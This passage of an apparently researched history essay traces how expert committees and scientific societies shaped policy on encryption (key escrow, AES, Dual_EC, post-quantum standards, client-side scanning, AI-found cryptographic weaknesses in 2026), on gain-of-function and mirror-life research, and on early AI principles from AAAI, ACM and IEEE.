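Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council for its own study. Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state, led a committee of 16 that included a former deputy director of the NSA, a former attorney general and Martin Hellman, an old critic of the agency. Thirteen members obtained security clearances and received secret briefings. The committee concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the public could debate encryption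 policy reasonably without the classified material.

That conclusion carried weight because most of the committee, unlike the 1980–81 study group on voluntary review, had seen such material. Dam's committee found that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States and that the government gradually relax export controls. It also advised officials to try key escrow (storing spare keys) in the government's own systems before promoting it to others.

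By then the Clinton administration had moved from Clipper to "key recovery", under which private companies could hold the spare keys. Eleven cryptographers and computer security specialists, among them Blaze, Diffie and Ronald Rivest, examined the idea in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). Officials had said they needed access at any hour, within two hours of a request, without the user's knowledge, and for products used around the world. The paper concluded that such a system would need thousands of companies and agencies to handle keys securely and to check one another's requests. Each would add a place where an insider could sell keys or an intruder could steal them.

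The authors took no position on whether governments ought to have access, and discussed only the risks and costs of providing it. No government agency had appointed them, but several worked for AT&T, Microsoft or Sun Microsystems, and the computer industry wanted to export strong encryption. They also came from a small circle. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International took part in all three studies, and Diffie in two.

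In January 2000 the government dropped most of its export restrictions. The experts had supplied arguments, but companies had also lobbied hard, foreign competitors were selling strong encryption, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had challenged the controls in court.

### An open competition

The Data Encryption Standard was by then clearly too weak. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. NIST had already begun looking for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and chose a procedure very different from the one that had made cryptographers suspicious in the 1970s.

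In September 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher that encrypted data in 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Designers had to publish their specifications, explain their choices and give up royalties if they won. NIST accepted 15 candidates and asked everyone, including the rival teams, to attack them. It held three public workshops, each near the time and place of a conference that specialists were likely to attend. The first took place in California just before Crypto '98, the annual conference of the cryptographers' association IACR. Audience members found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's candidate, on the day its designers presented it.

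In August 1999 NIST cut the list of candidates to five finalists. At the last workshop, in New York in April 2000, participants filled in a questionnaire about them.

| Finalist | Designers | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen (Belgium) | 86 |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen (Britain, Israel, Norway) | 59 |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and colleagues (United States) | 31 |
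| RC6 | Ronald Rivest and colleagues at RSA Laboratories (United States) | 23 |
| MARS | IBM (United States) | 13 |

The questionnaire did not bind NIST, which chose Rijndael that October and issued the standard in November 2001. NIST considered all five finalists secure enough and preferred Rijndael for its combination of security, speed and flexibility. Some cryptographers would have accepted a slower standard to get Serpent's larger safety margin, but they could read NIST's reasons and the published attacks and judge the decision for themselves. NIST, a US agency, had also picked a Belgian design over two from American companies, which made it hard to accuse the agency of favouritism.

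The competition gave researchers a real part in making a standard without a society representing them. Teams argued for their own designs, and a good attack on a design counted regardless of who found it. But the competition relied on companies and universities to fund years of work, and it attracted people who already had the time and training.

### Dual_EC and the review of NIST

NIST used competitions for some standards, but not for the one it published in 2006 for generating the random numbers that systems use to make their keys. One of its four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was slow, and researchers soon showed that its output was slightly biased.

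They then found something worse. The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical set whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is not. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it does two things:

1. It computes *sQ* and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate, leaving out 16 bits.
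2. It computes *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, that person can take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this at the Crypto conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*, and nobody outside could tell whether anyone did.

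NIST kept Dual_EC in its standard for years afterwards. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC and later removed it. Researchers had identified the danger and published it at the field's main conference six years before the leak, but nothing obliged NIST to answer them, and Dual_EC had no rival designers with a reason to keep raising the problem.

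NIST asked its standing advisory committee to review what had happened. The committee appointed seven outside experts, including Rivest, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who had recently been IACR's president. In July 2014 the experts recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers. They said NIST could still seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when warranted. They also wanted NIST to work more closely with academic researchers, use open competitions where it could, and keep a public record of how it developed each standard. Because the law required NIST to consult the NSA, they suggested that NIST seek changes to any requirement that compromised its independence.

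IACR also took a public position that year, something its founders had not planned for it to do. Members meeting in Copenhagen in May 2014 adopted a resolution against mass surveillance and "the undermining of cryptographic solutions and standards". The resolution did not commit the association to a position on any particular law, and only people at the meeting could take part in adopting it.

### Choosing the post-quantum standards

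NIST returned to open selection for its next big set of standards. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods that protect most internet traffic, so in 2016 NIST asked for post-quantum methods, which run on ordinary computers but resist attack by quantum ones. It received 82 submissions, accepted 69 for the first round and narrowed them down over several rounds of published analysis and conferences.

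Some candidates failed late. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, showed that he could break a version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, which NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core. The failures suggest that open review works, but also that surviving five years of it is weaker evidence of security than people might hope.

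NIST announced its first four algorithms in July 2022 and issued three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA provide digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA uses different mathematics, as does HQC, which NIST selected in 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM.

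Bernstein, who had entered his own designs in the contest, accused NIST of overstating the security of one version of ML-KEM's predecessor. He also sued for records of the NSA's involvement. His complaint shows a limit of the open method, because outsiders could see the candidates and the attacks, but NIST still evaluated them in private and consulted the NSA.

### Keys under doormats

By the 2010s the dispute over spare keys had moved to smartphones and messaging apps. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that runs the service cannot read the messages even if a court orders it to. FBI director James Comey warned that investigators were "going dark" and wanted companies to find a way to comply with warrants.

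The eleven people who wrote the 1997 paper responded in July 2015 with *Keys Under Doormats*, joined by four new colleagues, including Susan Landau, who had written most of the ACM study. *Keys Under Doormats* argued that the risks had grown since the 1990s because far more of the economy now depended on computers. Many services now discarded each key after use so that a thief who stole one could not read old messages, and guaranteed access would mean giving up this protection. Access would also make systems more complicated and therefore more prone to faults. Whoever stored the keys would become a target for criminals and foreign spies. The paper also asked which governments would get access, since a company that complied with US demands would find it hard to refuse the Chinese government.

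Comey told senators that month that the experts might be right, but added, "I'm not sure they've really tried." He had something of a point about incentives, because few companies would pay to develop a feature their customers disliked. But he did not identify a design that the experts had overlooked. They had asked officials to specify one so that others could test it, as Blaze had tested Clipper.

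In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks and, in some cases, the systems carriers used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then recommended encrypted messaging to people at high risk. The intrusion supported the authors on one point, since it involved the kind of target they had described, but it does not prove that every access system would fail.

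### Scanning on the device

Governments and child-protection groups turned to client-side scanning, which leaves the encryption unchanged. Software on the user's device checks a picture before the device encrypts it. In August 2021 Apple announced such a system for photographs being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would compute a short code from each picture and compare it with codes for known images of child sexual abuse. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would examine the pictures and report confirmed cases.

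In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check pictures being uploaded to iCloud against a list of codes for known child sexual abuse images. Within weeks researchers had extracted the matching software and produced harmless pictures with the same codes as others. That October 14 specialists, eleven of whom had also written *Keys Under Doormats*, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*. *Bugs in Our Pockets* argued that abusers could alter pictures to avoid a match and that others could plant pictures to incriminate someone. Its larger objection was that a government could add political material to the list without users being able to tell. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

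Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence and cybersecurity, published a detailed reply in July 2022. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations. For example, child-protection groups in several countries could jointly verify the list, so that no single government controlled it. This would make secret additions harder, but it would not stop a legislature from openly ordering a second list once the software was on people's phones.

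In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation under which authorities could order services, including encrypted ones, to detect known and new images of child sexual abuse and attempts by adults to groom children. Several hundred scientists objected in an open letter in July 2023, and more letters followed as the text changed. In May 2024 signatories estimated how many false alarms scanning could produce. WhatsApp users send about 140 billion messages a day. If software tested one in a hundred and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, it would produce 1.4 million false alarms daily. The calculation is most relevant to new images and grooming, which software has to classify without a known example to match, because matching known images produces far fewer errors.

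Child-protection groups answered that the scientists were giving too little weight to the harm done to children. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 36 million reports of suspected exploitation in 2023, most of them from services owned by Meta, which was then extending end-to-end encryption. The groups said that companies would make many fewer reports once they could no longer see the material, and that victims suffer again each time their images circulate. In April 2024 police chiefs from across Europe called on companies and governments to stop encryption from blocking access to evidence. They said society did not have to choose between privacy and public safety.

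The letters had more signatories than the earlier papers had authors, and from many more countries. More than 500 people had signed one by September 2025. Because signing is voluntary, that number does not show how many researchers disagreed or had no opinion. The scientists' expertise was strongest on what scanning could detect and how people might misuse it. They offered no comparable estimate of how much abuse would go unnoticed without scanning, and their training gave them no special authority to weigh that abuse against the risks of scanning.

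The European Parliament sided largely with the scientists in November 2023, when it voted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. Member states remained divided until November 2025, when they agreed on a position that dropped compulsory detection and let companies continue to scan voluntarily. They also asked the Commission to consider later whether compulsory detection was necessary. Both sides therefore entered negotiations on the final law with texts that would not force companies to scan encrypted messages.

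### Weaknesses found by AI, 2026

Until late 2026, AI companies published their work on breaking codes much as academics did. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic released in July, one on HAWK, a signature scheme, and an improved one on a weakened version of AES. An unreleased model had produced both.

On 16 November the company privately sent several cryptographers results on lattices, the basis of two of NIST's post-quantum standards. Rumours spread, including false claims that RSA had been broken. Twenty-one cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to advise on responsible disclosure and on communicating with those affected, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. Otto (2026) noted at the time in *Cryptographers form review group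 in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break. Knodel (2026) observed in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that news of the group increased the speculation it was meant to calm.

Anthropic published the results on 30 November. The same day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained why they did not threaten current systems. The new attack needs a large quantum computer. The number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected as one dimension of the lattice problem increases, but NIST's standards keep that dimension fixed at 256 and increase security in another way. Against the smallest versions in use, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery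 is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers supported the security of lattice methods.

The group expected others to improve the attack, so it advised users to choose the highest security level their systems could support and to make each method easy to replace. It wanted NIST to standardise more alternatives and urged AI companies to share what they had tried, including the systems that had resisted attack. In this case, independent specialists had received the findings early, examined them and published an assessment that anyone could check.

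Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and other agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affected some cryptography already in use. The agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. NIST (2026) said the next day that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. The cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST seemed to be referring to the published lattice papers, not the secret findings. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

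On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", according to Anthropic (2026). The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

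It is normal in computer security to withhold the details of an attack while users replace the vulnerable system. But the secrecy also stopped most cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses were, and administrators had to decide what to replace first without knowing what was weak. Some specialists tried to infer the weaknesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which algorithms the NSA singled out in its guidance and suspected that ordinary computers could break common 256-bit elliptic curves.

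The NSA has also sought control over later research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI work on cryptography at its request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report of 6 December carried by Geo News. Two unnamed sources said the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive work in the AI industry and a "first look" at significant findings. Under the voluntary scheme of 1981, authors could publish regardless of the NSA's opinion. Reuters could not establish whether the new proposals would be binding or who would enforce them.

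OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds. Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies could do the same research. The pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, one source told Reuters, and by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Clearance requirements could also bar foreign cryptographers from their own results if the government classified those results. The companies' joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

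CIRG's assessment covered only the lattice papers and came out five days before the joint statement. Soghoian wrote that, as of 7 December, academic cryptographers had largely been silent about the undisclosed findings. He wanted the government to brief them and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly. As he understood it, those who already knew the details had agreed to secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they went public.

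## Divided biologists and the rules on dangerous pathogen research, 2011–2026

Computer security researchers seldom disagreed with one another in public about government access to encryption, while biologists have argued openly since 2011 about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new properties. Much of this work is harmless, but a few experiments make dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say the results help countries prepare for pandemics. Critics fear that a laboratory accident or misuse of the published methods could start one.

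### Two bird-flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each had used NIH money to alter the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it.

US officials sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that could be misused. The board could not stop publication or order changes, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, so the decision was up to the journals. Leading journal editors, including those of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), had agreed in 2003 that they would sometimes alter or reject a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefits.

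In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the work, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *Science* and *Nature* were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. In January about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

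The World Health Organization then held a meeting in Geneva, and afterward 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government asked its board to look at revised versions of the papers. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes the board's meeting that March, where Francis Collins, the NIH director, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, argued for publication. This time the board backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

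Members gave more than one reason for the reversal. The new information made the viruses seem less dangerous, and the virologist Michael Imperiale found the public health case for sharing the results compelling. Another member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction was unworkable because no agency would take responsibility for passing the details to those who needed them. Michael Osterholm, who was in the minority, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. His complaint was reasonable even if the majority was right about the papers, because the research funder had both convened the board and argued one side before it.

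In October 2012, ASM's journal *mBio* printed commentaries for and against ending the pause, according to Infection Control Today's *Virus Experts Address the Moratorium on Potentially Hazardous H5N1 Influenza Research* (2012). ASM did not try to settle the question for its members. The researchers resumed work in early 2013, after governments tightened some safety rules.

### The rival groups of 2014

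In a 2014 paper in *PLOS Medicine*, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Alison Galvani of Yale used records of laboratory infections to argue that each such study carried a small but real risk of starting a pandemic. Some prominent virologists replied that the pair had misread the records and exaggerated the danger.

That July, Lipsitch helped gather about 20 people, most of them academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The timing was lucky, because federal laboratories had just disclosed a possible exposure of staff to anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox virus and a mistaken shipment of dangerous flu virus. The government had also just dismissed the longest-serving members of its biosecurity board. One of them, Arturo Casadevall, was at the meeting and took calls from reporters.

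Some participants in the Cambridge Working Group (2014) wanted a moratorium, while others thought this too hostile to experiments. The group settled on a statement that experiments creating potential pandemic pathogens "should be curtailed" until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of their risks and benefits.

Vincent Racaniello, a Columbia virologist, attacked the Cambridge statement on his podcast, which the American Society for Microbiology sponsored, and announced a rival group. He, Paul Duprex of Boston University and Sean Whelan of Harvard had already been discussing how to defend their field. Their statement appeared two weeks after the Cambridge one.

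| | Cambridge Working Group | Scientists for Science |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 18, including epidemiologists, microbiologists, a law professor, an ethicist and two people from advocacy groups | 36, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and other prominent virologists |
| View of the risk | Even the most secure laboratories have accidents, and one involving a new flu strain could be impossible to control | Researchers can do the work safely, under far more regulation than existed in 1975 |
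| View of the benefits | Researchers should compare them with what safer methods could achieve | Often unexpected and slow to appear, so hard to weigh in advance |
| Demand | Curtail the experiments until an assessment is complete, perhaps through a modern Asilomar | Improve facilities and training instead of limiting types of experiment, and hold any further debate under a neutral host |

Scientists for Science suggested ASM or the National Academy of Sciences as the host. ASM was an odd choice for a neutral host, because its members did the research in question and it sponsored the podcast on which Racaniello had announced the group. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, later signatories included several scientists at Fauci's institute, who signed as private individuals.

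Hundreds of researchers signed one statement or the other. Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017), in *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, matched 378 signatories with 19,257 of their publications to see what predicted their choice. Virologists and immunologists tended to sign for Scientists for Science, and their specialty predicted their choice better than their co-authors' positions did. The Cambridge signatories came from a wider range of fields, including public health and evolutionary genetics, and the best predictor of their choice was whether their past collaborators had signed too.

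The study suggests that virologists trusted the precautions because they knew them firsthand. They also had more to lose from restrictions, although most signatories on both sides did no gain-of-function work. The data cannot separate these explanations, or show whether the Cambridge signatories persuaded their colleagues or had always worked with like-minded people.

The groups also disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Imperiale signed both statements. In a comment reproduced in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), he and a co-author who had signed the Cambridge statement said that neither had ever supported a moratorium. The number of signatures therefore does not show how many scientists supported or opposed a ban.

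### What each side obtained

In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and ordered a study of risks and benefits. The Cambridge group got the assessment it had asked for, along with a halt that went further than some of its members wanted. The National Academies held a symposium that December, giving Scientists for Science the neutral host it had sought. *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, reports that one speaker asked whether costly safeguards were the best use of limited money.

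The pause also affected research that neither group had been arguing about. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins, a founding signatory of Scientists for Science, had to stop all his laboratory's work on ordinary seasonal flu, though he had not proposed to create a new virus.

In 2016 the biosecurity board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function studies needed extra scrutiny. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a review committee in the Department of Health and Human Services. The department did not name the committee's members. Critics of the experiments had won a review before funding, but NIH's parent department ran it, much like the arrangement the Senate had objected to in 1977.

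Researchers disliked the system too. One scientist, speaking anonymously, told Undark that they had applied in February 2022 to study mutations already found in the virus that causes Covid-19. NIH's reviewers thought the project worth funding, but the committee rejected it in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The department did not respond to the details of this single account. Imperiale, who read a summary, had no doubt that the process had been too slow, but was unsure whether the project needed special review.

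### Covid-19 and a brief agreement

The pandemic made the specialists' dispute partisan. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, that had received NIH money. In early 2023 dozens of virologists warned in the *Journal of Virology*, an ASM publication, that congressional hearings could feed an "anti-science, fear-based movement". The same year Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, co-founded Biosafety Now to campaign for strict, independent regulation. He considered even Lipsitch's side too mild, and told Undark that "a group of insiders" had for years made policies designed not to hinder research.

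In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a new policy to take effect a year later. It extended special review to more experiments but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to *Science*'s *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, marking it down for secrecy about which projects the government reviewed. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who had often warned against impeding virus research, was also largely positive.

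Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would go further, giving a board appointed by the president a veto over federal funding for risky research. Nickels was among the scientists his office consulted. ASM opposed the bill, arguing that it added little to the new policy. Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist who had written the first draft of the Cambridge statement, feared political interference and urged the two camps of 2014 to oppose the bill together. A Senate committee approved it with support from both parties in 2024 and sent a new version to the full Senate in September 2025.

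### The order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

The 2024 policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other researchers called it vague. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics.

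The White House missed its deadline by almost a year. NIH hired Nickels as an adviser on the new policy but let him go in August 2025. He told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared in July. Earlier rules had mostly covered listed pathogens or those that might cause a pandemic, but this one covers any biological agent. It works in three steps:

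1. Researchers and their institutions check each proposal against seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment.
2. If a project seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, and could do serious harm to society, the government will not fund it.
3. If a project only "could potentially" produce such an outcome, a new independent board reviews it and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.

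Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity on a US list. However, the White House will have a group of agencies monitor the use of AI in biology.

Funding agencies set up the board and still make the final decision, so Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, was only partly right when he wrote that they would no longer evaluate their own work. The policy requires the government to publish board members' names, an improvement on the anonymous committee of 2017. It calls for experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement but gives scientific societies no role in choosing them.

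ASM (2026) objected the next day that the definitions were too broad for such heavy penalties and that the line between "dangerous" and "potential" research was ambiguous. The policy's text is ambiguous on this point, because it allows "potential" research after review but defines the required safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, preferred to invest in facilities and training. Scientists for Science had made the same case in 2014.

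Lipsitch said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought its purpose was to frighten researchers away from infectious disease altogether, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report. Both had welcomed the 2024 rules, from opposite sides, and both were unhappy with the replacement. But reporters have quoted the two so often that their agreement is weak evidence of what most microbiologists think.

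### Researchers warn about mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be an organism built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They thought such bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to make them, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed they would be safe.

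One author, the University of Minnesota biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Others were immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists, so the group had expertise on infection that Asilomar had lacked in 1975. David Relman and Thomas Inglesby, also authors, had signed the Cambridge statement. The group published its reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages and invited others to find mistakes in it.

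Meetings followed in 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and the University of Manchester in September. By then the main dispute was over how early research toward mirror cells should stop. The authors wanted to protect chemists' existing work on individual mirror molecules as possible drugs, but some of the same techniques could help researchers make a mirror cell. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

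A footnote in the US policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Some scientists still consider a ban premature, but the authors obtained their main request from the US government within 20 months. The Cambridge group got a funding ban only after twelve years, and its best-known member found that ban confusing. Mirror life was an easier case because few researchers were working on it, and no one's current grants, students or patients depended on completing a mirror organism. Flu researchers would have had to give up work they were already doing and believed to be useful.

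### Asilomar, fifty years on

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the 50th anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference. The organisers, from Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute, invited social scientists, ethicists, security specialists and younger researchers as well as biologists. They put biological weapons on the programme, which David Baltimore had ruled out as a subject in 1975.

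Small groups of participants wrote appeals, called entreaties, for individuals to support, rather than everyone voting on a single set of rules. An appeal not to create mirror life attracted broad agreement, but participants made less progress on pathogen research. Paul Friedrichs, who had led the Biden White House's pandemic office, urged those drafting statements to "highlight the promise of these technologies", because the new administration was making deep cuts to science. Biosafety Now's *spineless again* took this as a request to play down the risks, and mocked the idea that scientists needed more time to define dangerous research. Friedrichs's worry about the cuts was understandable, but outsiders have a reason to discount a meeting's advice if participants soften their warnings to protect research budgets.

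Scholars draw different lessons from the original Asilomar conference. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) argue that scientists can regulate themselves. They credit the first NIH guidelines to researchers' willingness to pause their work and to talk to other disciplines, the press and the public, an openness they say nobody has matched since. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut argues that the way Asilomar is remembered encourages scientists to decide by themselves which risks are real, and leaves everyone else to react afterwards. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, blames experts for keeping the argument among themselves until Covid-19 brought in the politicians. This criticism is a little unfair to the two groups of 2014, which argued in public, but it fits the closed committee that reviewed projects after 2017.

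In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of the first Asilomar conference, with a policy covering all biological hazards. The new policy would loosen requirements for low-risk research and strengthen local biosafety committees. NIH held six regional listening sessions before drafting it and gave the public two months to comment.

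## AI societies before there were AI laws, 2008–2022

For most of this period, AI researchers had few binding rules to debate. Laws on privacy, discrimination and product safety covered some uses of AI, but the first comprehensive AI statute, the EU's AI Act, came in 2024. In the meantime, societies, conferences and expert groups wrote principles. These were easy to issue, but most had an effect only if an agency, a legislature or a standards committee used them.

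### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. Nearly all were AI researchers, although one of the three subgroups dealt with ethics and law.

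After months of emails and calls, 19 of the panelists met at Asilomar in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, admit that they chose the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the symbolism of meeting where biologists had met in 1975, but thought their own situation was very different. The biologists had faced a sudden advance and a moratorium, while AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing.

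The panel doubted that computers would soon design ever more intelligent successors, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists were not worried about them. Members still wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. They also warned that criminals might build malware that gathered information about its victims, and that courts might struggle to assign liability when an autonomous system caused harm.

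In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the panel saw no great urgency, but that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. The panel's members were experts on how AI systems worked in 2009, but this expertise was of limited help in predicting how fast the systems would improve.

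The chairs called their report interim, and AAAI's website has no final version. No law or agency rule is traceable to the report, and its main result was another study. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) describes how he persuaded Stanford University to host a programme in which a new panel would report every five years for a century. The first panel, chaired by AAAI panel member Peter Stone, reported in 2016 that it had found no reason to consider AI an imminent threat to humankind.

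### Principles and standards from ACM and IEEE

ACM chose a narrower subject, the use of algorithms to make decisions about people's jobs, credit or prison sentences. Its US policy council approved seven principles in January 2017, and its European policy committee endorsed them that May:

1. Designers and users should know how a system could be biased.
2. Regulators should encourage ways for people to question decisions and get them corrected.
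3. Institutions should answer for decisions made by their algorithms, even if they cannot explain them in detail.
4. Institutions should, where possible, explain their procedures and particular decisions.
5. Builders should describe how they collected the training data.
6. Institutions should keep records that auditors can check if they suspect harm.
7. Institutions should test their models, including for discrimination, and preferably publish the results.

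Matthews (2020), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, explains that the principles were meant to make human oversight possible and did not prescribe specific ethics for AI systems. This kept ACM close to its members' expertise. Computer scientists can say what records an auditor needs, but they have no special authority on which differences in treatment are unfair. The statement was also mildly worded, in that it only encouraged explanations and allowed trade secrets as a reason to limit who could examine the data.

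A working group drafted the text and the whole policy council approved it. ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) adds that the council's statements do not necessarily represent ACM's views. By 2021 the council's successor had just over 130 members, while ACM had about 100,000.

The principles' later influence is hard to establish. In July 2021 NIST asked for advice on a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, and the next month the committee sent it the statement and ACM's code of ethics, according to ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). NIST's framework of January 2023 also recommends accountability, transparency and the management of harmful bias, but dozens of other documents had recommended the same things by then, so the resemblance is weak evidence of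 ACM's influence. A committee of the Maryland legislature received the ACM US Public Policy Council's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) as testimony in 2022. That October, ACM issued an expanded list of nine principles, which also covered whether an organisation had the competence and authority to build a system.

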